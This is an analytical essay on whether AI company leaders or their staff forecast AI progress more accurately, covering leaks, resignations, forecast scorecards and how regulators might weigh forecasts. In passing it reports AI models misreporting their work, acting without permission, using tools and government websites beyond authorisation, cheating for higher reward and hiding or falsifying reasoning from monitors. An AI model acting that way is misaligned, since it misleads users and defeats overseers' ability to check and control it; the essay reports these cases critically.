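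Altman may have been confident because he knew what reasoning models could do. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023, more than a year before Orion disappointed, OpenAI's researchers saw the first results that convinced them they could scale up such models. This fits the idea that leaders expect faster progress because they know more. But o1 was already public when the employees spoke, so they knew about the new method too. They may never have thought that AI as a whole had stalled. The Decoder drew that conclusion itself when it wrote that language models seemed "to have hit a ceiling".

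Orion turned out to be a poor predictor even of later progress in pretraining. Pachocki writes that by September 2026, better pretraining had made OpenAI's models much smarter even without step-by-step reasoning. The leak was a good reason in 2024 to expect less from Orion, but a much weaker reason to expect little from later models.

### OpenAI's research intern

Altman was more specific a year later, saying in an October 2025 livestream that OpenAI was on track to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" that needed no human help by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). Pachocki gave March 2028 for the AI researcher and called the dates goals. There seems to be no published forecast by OpenAI's staff for either system, so outsiders can't tell whether employees thought the dates were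 realistic.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published several measurements of how its researchers were using AI agents.

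| What OpenAI measured | Result by July or August 2026 | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time agents spent working | 3.1 workdays for every human workday | Counts effort, whether or not it was useful |
| Cost of the median researcher's use | More than $600 a day at public prices | Counts spending |
| Experiments per person running them | Highest since tracking began in January 2025 | Available computing power also grew |
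| Success on tasks that researchers set | Generally rising since January | An AI system judged the outcomes |
| Successful tasks of four to eight hours that needed human intervention | More than half | These tasks are shorter than "a few days" |

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI both defined the goal and judged for itself whether it had met it. A more convincing test would have given the same assignments to agents and human interns, then had researchers grade the results without knowing who had done which.

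OpenAI probably met its goal by its own definition. That definition allows for human direction, so the frequent interventions don't mean it fell short. Greenblatt's software experiments that spring also suggest AI could already do well-defined work of this length. But someone who heard "intern-level research assistant" in 2025 could reasonably have expected a system that needed less supervision.

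OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that many people there had the impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress". A company would be unlikely to publish the opposite, so what employees did is more informative. Researchers posted fewer requests on one of the main internal channels for technical help. Attendance fell at office hours that several teams held for researchers with faulty experiments, and one team stopped holding them. People don't stop asking colleagues for help to please their employer, so agents were probably solving real problems for them.

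Meeting the first date is only modest evidence that OpenAI will meet the second, March 2028. The company kept that target and reported "strong progress" towards it. But high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. An automated researcher would have to take over much of that work, which agents had so far helped with least. Two months later, Epoch AI tested models on its own work and found similar weaknesses.

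### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September it cancelled the release of the new model because of concerns its researchers raised during internal tests. The Wall Street Journal first reported the cancellation in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026).

The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press ahead without asking permission. Jain said it sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

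The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI would not release the model. By late November, the company was selling a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Nobody involved seems to have doubted that GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable, and part of the problem came from the same trait that made it useful. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Jain described the model as having become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. A model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but it may also get past obstacles put there on purpose.

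Leaders and staff evidently agreed in the end, since the company gave up a launch that was days or weeks away. This shows that OpenAI's leaders sometimes act on their researchers' warnings, but not how often. If they had overruled the researchers and nothing had gone wrong, the public might never have heard about it.

### Resignations and the Axios report

Some employees were not reassured. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, warning that the company was reckless to continue developing advanced AI. Nolan reports that Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters in November, on the day the company's shares began trading.

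David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument that OpenAI's approach of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

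Robinson and Coxon put their names to their criticism and gave up their jobs, so they probably meant it. But their resignations don't show what the colleagues who stayed believed.

The broadest claim about staff opinion appeared on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to keep future models for their own use.

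The sources gave two technical reasons. First, models trained by trial and error learn to cheat when cheating earns a higher score, and more capable models are better at it. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking.

Researchers and other employees told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

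OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of a model. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed in its reply that many employees were worried.

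### Capability, safety and calls to slow down

Separating claims about what AI can do from claims about whether it is safe makes the statements from that autumn easier to compare.

| Date in 2026 | Who | On capability | On safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 September | Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | The next few years will probably bring jumps at least as large as recent ones | No company can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer |
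| 28 September | OpenAI's researchers and Jain | GPT-6.1 Astra is more capable than earlier models | It deceives users and exceeds its permissions too often |
| 3 October | Robinson, formerly of OpenAI | Systems are becoming more capable | Companies are not careful enough |
| 24 November | Axios' sources | Unreleased models are far more powerful than public ones | Many employees think nobody can release them safely |
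| 30 November | Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | AI is already speeding up science, and superintelligence lies ahead | Developers should limit how far it surpasses people |

Leaders and staff did not disagree about capability. Their statements about safety are also closer than employees' complaints about executives might suggest. Pachocki wrote that he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) titled their article about OpenAI's position *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

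Staff at OpenAI largely welcomed Pachocki's essay. One employee, posting as "vie", wrote that colleagues had held this attitude for as long as vie had worked there, but that the company's public statements had not shown it enough. If that is right, the essay narrowed a gap between what the company told the public and what its employees thought. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for AI that improves itself, supported voluntary slowdowns but doubted that every company could be relied on to make them.

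Leaders at Anthropic took longer to call for a slowdown. When OpenAI paused some work on its models in August, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The following month, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The head of Anthropic's alignment research cited Amodei's essay and wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

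On 30 November, six days after the Axios report, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for building smarter AI and for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

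Employees could agree with all of this and still think that executives were not doing enough. A leader who wants every company to slow down together can continue at full speed until the others agree. Pauses may also achieve less than they seem to. In August, new security rules made it harder for OpenAI's researchers to use the Astra model. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, so total use in the work OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

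However, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after agents exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. A week later, in September, it gave up a product launch. The public record doesn't establish whether executives were out of touch, and the employees who thought so may not have known what their leaders were discussing in private.

### What a leak can prove

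How much a leak proves depends on its subject. To report how a particular model performed, a journalist needs only one honest person who has seen the results, and outsiders can often check the claim later. The release of GPT-4.5 confirmed the accounts of Orion within four months, and OpenAI confirmed the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra on the day the story appeared. The claim that Anthropic and OpenAI had much stronger models than they were selling is also well supported, since an unreleased version of Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

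Leaked documents can be better evidence than interviews because they were written at the time, without hindsight. Lovely (2026) relied on internal Slack messages in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. However, whoever leaks the messages decides which ones a reporter sees.

It is much harder to establish from a leak what "many employees" believe. More than two dozen sources are enough to show that several people at these companies hold a view. But Nolan reports that Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, so even if all of Axios' sources worked there, they would be only about 0.5% of its staff.

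The main problem is that the sources are not a random sample. Employees who are alarmed or disappointed have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who think things are going well. The small number of sources matters less. If someone picked 25 employees at random and all of them thought the strongest models unsafe, it would be reasonable to conclude that most of the workforce agreed.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If a share *s* of employees hold a view, and each of them is *k* times as likely to talk as a colleague who doesn't, then the share of sources who hold it is

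*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

If only 10% of a company's employees think its models are unsafe, but they are 20 times as likely as their colleagues to talk to reporters, about 69% of sources will hold that view. The share would be the same if half of all employees held the view and were only 2.2 times as likely to talk. A reporter who hears it from about two thirds of sources therefore can't tell from that share whether 10% or half of employees hold it.

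The risks of talking to reporters make leaked views even less representative of staff as a whole. Bot Mutiny cites a Journal report that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Unless the law protects people who speak out, those with mild concerns will probably keep quiet, and reporters will hear mainly from those who feel most strongly. Employees who own shares in the company have another reason to keep quiet. An Anthropic employee who publicly called its models unsafe in November might have lowered the value of their own stock.

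Some sources may also talk because they want to influence what happens. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) suggests that insiders' warnings may be the next best way to slow the industry as long as governments don't force it to slow down. This gives worried employees a reason to describe their view as widespread, though it doesn't make their warnings false.

Axios' sources described their colleagues' opinions as well as their own, so together they may have known the views of hundreds of people. That makes the report more informative than a poll of two dozen. But people tend to discuss their opinions with colleagues who agree with them, and at Google even employees who sat near one another made similar bets. A safety researcher could truthfully say that nearly everyone they know is worried, even if most of the sales department has hardly thought about it.

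Reporters then select again, favoring what is new, so they are less likely to report that employees broadly agree with the chief executive, even when that is true. Mills describes disagreement among insiders, which makes the account more credible, but does not say how many sources were on each side or how many worked at each company.

The companies could settle the question with a simple anonymous survey. Anthropic, which polled its staff about AI in August, could ask them how likely it is that the company can safely release its strongest model within a year, then publish the answers by department and seniority.

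### Disappointment in 2024, alarm in 2026

In 2024, employees were less impressed by OpenAI's next model than Altman's public remarks suggested, and complained that it was not as good as people expected. In 2026, employees and leaders agreed that the newest models were very capable. The employees who spoke to reporters were more worried about safety than they thought their leaders were, and complained that the models were too powerful to control.

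Part of this reversal may come from what reporters considered news. In 2024 readers expected each new GPT model to be a huge improvement, so a disappointing one was news. By late 2026 readers already knew that AI was improving quickly, but it was news that the people building it were frightened. Still, reporters' choices can't explain all of the change, because Orion was only a modest improvement and the models of 2026 could solve famous open problems.

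Employees may have been right in 2024 and still judge models the same way, despite the reversal. The same engineer could have correctly found Orion disappointing then and an unreleased model alarming two years later.

Neither leak included a dated forecast of capability, so neither shows that staff and leaders expected different things by a particular date. In the Axios report, Mills writes that recent breakthroughs "shocked researchers" at both companies, whereas top AI leaders had long forecast that AI would one day far surpass people in almost every field. The shocked researchers had presumably expected less of the models. Some of the alarm in 2026 may therefore have come from staff who had doubted their leaders' forecasts and were starting to believe them, though the speed may have surprised the leaders too.

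## Whose forecasts have been more accurate

No public dataset on AI companies allows a fair comparison of leaders' and staff's forecasts. To make one, someone would have to ask both groups the same question at the same time, then wait for an outcome that nobody could dispute.

The comparison would also take many questions. Suppose leaders typically give a 70% chance to events to which staff give 60%. A researcher would need about 180 unrelated questions with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of telling which group was right, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance.

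The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closest to the right design for comparing leaders' forecasts with those of staff. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), 20 of the panel's 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between the panel's groups of experts showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But the published comparisons combine the 20 employees with the other 56 industry members, and the companies' leaders haven't answered the questions.

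The average expert on the panel expected 23% of its members to choose the scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 as the closest match to reality. This figure is one of the panel's best-known results, but it isn't the probability of that scenario. The organisers corrected their report in November 2025 after critics pointed this out.

### How the earlier forecasts turned out

In the table, "too early" means that the forecaster expected something sooner than it happened, and "too late" means the opposite.

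| Who | When | What they expected | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1986 | To lose one Shuttle in 100,000 flights | NASA lost two in 135 | Far too optimistic |
| Working engineers on the Shuttle | 1986 | To lose about one in 100 | NASA lost two in 135 | About right |
| Staff at Xanadu, in a market | 1990 | A 70% chance of delivering before Deng Xiaoping died | Xanadu did not deliver in time | Too early |
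| Staff at Google, in a market | 2005–07 | Projects to finish on time | Prices were about 24 cents per dollar too high | Too early |
| Musk | 2013–23 | Eight advances in self-driving, due from 2016 to 2023 | Tesla missed all eight dates | Too early |
| Moore, a Tesla engineer | March 2021 | Musk's date for that year to be unrealistic | Tesla missed it | Right, but gave no date |
| Amodei | 2023 | AI that could pass for an educated person for an hour, in two or three years | His interviewer later agreed it had happened | Right |
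| Altman | November 2024 | "No wall" | AI kept improving | Too vague |
| OpenAI staff | November 2024 | Little from the Orion model, which they had already seen | OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5, not GPT-5 | Right |
| Developers in METR's trial | Early 2025 | AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24% | Tasks took 19% longer | Too optimistic |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI to write 90% of code in three to six months | Anthropic got there by January 2026, but only on a broad count | Probably too early |
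| Amodei | March 2025 | AI perhaps to write all code within a year | It did not at Anthropic | Too vague |
| Altman and Pachocki | October 2025 | A research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI announced one that month | On time, by OpenAI's own test |
| Greenblatt, an outsider | November 2025 | A 16-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | A model reached it in April | Too late |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | An in-house way to find jailbreaks by January 2027 | Anthropic finished it in October | Too late |

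Leaders and staff addressed the same question in only two of these cases, the Shuttle and Tesla, and the staff were more accurate both times. But people remember such disputes mainly because the leaders were wrong, and neither case involved a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. The table has no dated forecast by staff at either of those AI companies.

Leaders of AI companies have been more accurate about AI capability than Musk has been about cars. However, two of their successful forecasts were targets, and the companies themselves judged whether those targets had been met.

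*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an independent scorecard by AI Forecast Ledger, is less favorable. By August 2026, it had settled five of 12 predictions and counted one as correct, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include Amodei's forecast about code, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. However, the site picks "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than most. The annual State of AI Report graded 69 of its own forecasts and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without probabilities, readers can't tell how hard the forecasts were, or whether 33 out of 69 is a good result.

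### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The organisers found most of them through X and a newsletter. About three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic about AI's abilities.

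| Question | Starting level, counting OpenAI's o3 model | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (human experts' baseline is 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
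| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score and greatly underestimated the Cybench score, partly because some thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. One specialist, a researcher at Epoch, also forecast too high a score, writing in May that the FrontierMath result would clearly exceed 50%.

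The revenue forecast had the largest error, only part of which came from the outdated starting figure in the survey. Revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many forecasters expected it to double or triple. Tripling would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. That gives the median forecasts a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the forecasters had underestimated how much help AI could give someone without expertise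 in CBRN weapons.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the result, which is close to perfect calibration. On revenue, only 58% did. Both figures are much closer to 80% than the 36% that finance chiefs managed when forecasting the stock market. But everyone was forecasting the same few outcomes, so one surprise could have changed the figures a lot. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, however, found overconfidence on all sides in his own forecasting exercise.

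Epoch also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. On the benchmark questions, where higher scores are better, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a gap this small could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39).

The result matters for disputes inside AI companies because two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. One may think high scores mean AI will soon automate research, while the other thinks the tests leave out most of what makes research hard. An engineer who doubts the chief executive's date for powerful AI might therefore forecast the next model's scores just as accurately, and a year of accurate forecasts would not settle their disagreement.

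### Experts and superforecasters since 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts over four months in 2022. Organisers have since scored 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to what AI went on to achieve.

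| What AI achieved | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so expertise seems to have helped on AI. It didn't help in general, since the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology and weapons. For example, both groups expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

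Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat the formula either. A company that wants a better forecast of next year's test scores might therefore draw a trend line before asking its executives or engineers.

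The tournament can't yet show who is right about more distant events. Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risks. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster expected an advanced AI system, as defined by four tests, in 2060, while the median expert expected it in 2046. Only nine of those who answered that question were AI specialists.

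Superforecasters have since become more optimistic about AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel from April and May 2026. Participants forecast when AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. In 2022, experts had been the more optimistic group.

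Both groups were probably still too cautious. When the round began, models could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. While the survey was still open, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours. If this measure was doubling every four months, roughly the pace Anthropic had reported, models would have passed both forecasts within weeks.

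### Two former OpenAI employees

No forecast scoring from 2026 has a separate group for current AI company employees, but two former OpenAI employees published detailed forecasts that others can check.

Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, the scenario that Greenblatt compressed to test Anthropic's date. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures. By August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70% to 90%. The scenario's largest error was overestimating how much attention the public would pay to AI. It also wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026.

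Kokotajlo and his colleagues did this grading themselves. In April, a separate *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. Most of the others were still emerging or not yet testable. Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario also fits Kokotajlo's own expectations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median date for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out.

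Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast in June 2024 that AI would be doing the work of an AI researcher by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of his predictions and found three on track, one wrong and four still open or too early to judge. He correctly expected a huge rise in investment but wrongly expected freely available models to fall far behind. AI revenue was also well below the yearly rate of about $100 billion he had sketched. The scorecard relied heavily on Claude for its research, and one reader disputed the "wrong" verdict.

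These are the closest things to graded staff forecasts of powerful AI, and both have been fairly accurate so far. But the two men published because they thought very capable AI was close. Colleagues who expected slower progress had less reason to write a long scenario, so these two forecasts can't represent the views of OpenAI's staff as a whole.

### Where forecasters tend to go wrong

Since 2022, outside forecasters, including the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, have underestimated AI's test scores and mathematical ability more often than they have overestimated them. Leaders who predicted rapid progress were therefore more accurate about AI's abilities than most outside experts, although the dates they gave were often too early. This comparison doesn't include the leaders' own staff, so it doesn't show which of the two groups was more accurate.

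Forecasts of economic and social effects, by contrast, have been wrong in both directions. Epoch's forecasters expected too little revenue and too much public concern, while Aschenbrenner expected too much revenue. Patel has suggested that AI becomes impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics do. Epoch thought its results largely supported this, apart from revenue, which grew faster than either camp expected. Hardly any forecasts about jobs have reached their target dates yet.

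The one-year forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate than the tournament's forecasts of up to three years. The shorter horizon may not be the main reason, because the tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out and had different participants. The panel's forecast for the end of 2026 was inaccurate despite its short horizon.

Judgements of existing systems have been more accurate than predictions, but only where people could watch the system fail. The Shuttle's engineers, Moore and the employees who tested Orion could see such failures. The developers in METR's trial had to imagine how their work would have gone without AI, and they misjudged it.

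### Is the breakthrough always a few years away?

Critics often complain that AI leaders keep pushing back their predicted dates. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) made this complaint in its headline, and Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026) accused Amodei of predicting three times in ten months that AI would automate software engineering in six months. His March 2025 prediction was narrower because it covered only how much code AI would write.

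The complaint can be tested by dividing the number of months a forecast date has moved by the number of months between the two statements. A leader who sticks to a date scores 0, and one who always places the breakthrough the same distance ahead scores 1. Where a leader gave a range, the table uses its midpoint.

| Leader and milestone | Earlier statement | Later statement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
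| Amodei: AI better than people at almost everything | January 2025: two or three years | June 2026: a year or two | 0.3 |
| Anthropic, then Amodei: powerful AI | March 2025: late 2026 or early 2027 | June 2026: a year or two | 0.7 |
| Altman, then OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | October 2025: March 2028 | September 2026: March 2028 | 0 |
| Musk: full self-driving | February 2019: end of 2019 | July 2023: end of 2023 | 0.9 |
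| Musk: AI smarter than any person, later "AGI" | December 2024: end of 2025 | By mid-2026: end of 2026 | At least 0.7 |

Musk comes close to fitting the complaint. Amodei's result depends on which of two statements from early 2025, made only two months apart, is used as the starting point. His later date is also conditional, because he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI was likely if AI's scaling laws, which link computing power to ability, held for "only a year or two longer". If his date kept slipping by 0.3 years for each year that passed, it would arrive in the summer of 2028. If it slipped by 0.7 years, it would arrive around the start of 2032.

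In 2023 Amodei also spoke of "two or three years", but as a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out, he was then talking about AI that could hold an hour-long conversation, a much easier milestone than the one in his later forecasts. Critics who counted the 2023 forecast could make the pattern look stronger than it is.

Altman called OpenAI's date "plausible" when he announced it, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), and OpenAI has not changed it since. But the date is a target, and a company has little reason to abandon a target with 18 months left.

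AI researchers outside company leadership have moved their forecasts in the opposite direction, toward earlier dates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the year by which researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The wording of the question also made a 17-year difference to the answers, more than any change in the leaders' dates. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put the milestone 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

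## How governance should weigh the two kinds of forecast

Boards, evaluators and regulators have to decide whether to prepare now for powerful AI, and they rarely need a single best estimate of when it will arrive. The decision depends on the resources preparation would take as well as on the forecast.

### When a 20% chance is enough

Suppose a regulator could spend $100 million on a team to test AI models and on plans for emergencies. If powerful AI arrived early and nobody had prepared, it would cause $1 billion of damage, and the preparations would prevent $800 million of that. (All these figures are invented.) The spending is worthwhile if the chance of an early arrival is higher than

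*C* / *B*

where *C* is the cost of preparing and *B* is the damage it would prevent. Here the break-even chance is 100/800, or 12.5%.

| Chance of early arrival | Damage prevented, on average | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $400 million | Yes |
| 20% | $160 million | Yes |
| 6% | $48 million | No |

A founder who says 50% and an engineer who says 20% should both support this spending, despite their disagreement about timing. That disagreement affects the decision only when the break-even chance lies between their forecasts. For a $300 million pause that prevented the same damage, the break-even chance would be 37.5%, so the founder should support the pause and the engineer should oppose it.

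Over-preparing can waste money and cause harm. If the chance that powerful AI arrives early is 20%, then four times out of five the regulator will have spent $100 million on a team it did not yet need. Some of that money isn't wasted, because the team will still be useful if the technology comes later. Other losses are harder to recover. A pause can delay new medicines, and small developers may be unable to afford to comply with rules written for large ones. People may also ignore officials' next warning after a false alarm.

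If a disaster is large enough, the break-even chance falls below 1%, and even Greenblatt's 6% for early 2027 would justify expensive measures. The weak point of this argument is *B*, because a precaution that would not prevent the disaster is worth nothing, however bad the disaster is. A regulator therefore has to examine how well a measure works as carefully as it examines the forecast dates.

Anthropic reasoned in the same way when it bought less computing power than Amodei's forecast implied.

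### Combining several forecasts

A regulator with several forecasts needs one probability to compare with the break-even chance. This example uses 50% for Anthropic's official forecast, as Greenblatt read it, and 6% for Greenblatt's own. Nobody has published a figure for Anthropic's staff, so the example uses an invented 20%.

The simple average of the three forecasts is about 25%. The other common method averages the logarithms of the odds. An event with probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so the three forecasts have odds of 1, 0.25 and about 0.064. Averaging the logarithms and converting back is the same as multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root, which gives odds of about 0.25, or a probability of about 20%.

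The two methods differ most when one forecaster is nearly certain. If Greenblatt had said 0.1% instead of 6%, the simple average would have dropped only to 23%, but the log-odds average would have dropped to 6%. The log-odds average makes sense when a confident forecaster probably has good reasons. The simple average is safer when that forecaster might be relying on a mistaken theory, which is a serious possibility for a technology with no precedent. With Greenblatt's actual forecast of 6%, both averages are above 12.5%, so the regulator should prepare whichever method it uses.

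Equal weights are a reasonable starting point because too few forecasts have been scored to show whether leaders or staff deserve more weight. A regulator could still give staff more weight on what existing models get wrong, which staff see every day, than on when the next breakthrough will come.

### Why a hundred colleagues are not a hundred opinions

Agreement is strong evidence only when people reached the same view separately. Suppose the usual estimate of an event is 10%, and two forecasters each learn something different that raises their estimate to 20%. Each discovery multiplies the odds by 2.25, so someone who knew about both would multiply the odds twice and arrive at 36%. But if the two forecasters had read the same test result, the right answer would still be 20%. With five forecasters, the answer would be 86% if each had separate evidence and 20% if they had all seen the same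 test.

Colleagues at an AI company are much closer to the second case. They see the same results, attend the same meetings and often own the same shares. Many of them also took the job because they already believed in the technology. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging their forecasts removes as much error as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, another invented figure, 100 employees are worth about 4.8 independent forecasters. The 1,334 who answered Anthropic's August poll would be worth just under five, so asking more colleagues soon stops helping.

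It is better to count a company's leaders as one forecast, its staff as another and outsiders as a third, as in the example above. If each person counted equally, a thousand employees would outweigh a handful of executives who may know more. The three forecasts are still not fully independent, because staff hear what their leaders predict and outsiders such as Greenblatt use the same public measurements as the companies. Asking people for their numbers before they discuss the question prevents some of the copying.

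### Surveys, registered forecasts and markets

An outside organisation could survey a company's staff anonymously and put the same questions to its leaders. The main fault of leaks is that they come mostly from people with strong feelings, which a random sample would correct. A board could already commission such a survey, but no US law requires AI companies to allow one. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists anonymous staff surveys among the signs of a healthy attitude to risk. Those surveys ask whether employees feel able to raise concerns, not what they expect AI to do. The main weakness of a survey is that people face no penalty for a wrong answer, so they can answer carelessly or with the consequences in mind.

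Registering forecasts in advance and scoring them later gives forecasters a reason to be careful. The EU code goes further toward this than US law does. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, agree to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier, by their own scale, than any they have built so far. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and they have to explain their assumptions. They send the estimates to EU officials and don't have to publish them in full.

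A company can keep a forecast secret until the forecast date has passed and still have it scored. It first publishes a cryptographic hash of the forecast, a short code computed from the text, and later reveals the text itself. If anyone had altered the forecast in the meantime, the code would no longer match. The company would also have to commit to revealing every forecast, because otherwise it could register ten and show only the best.

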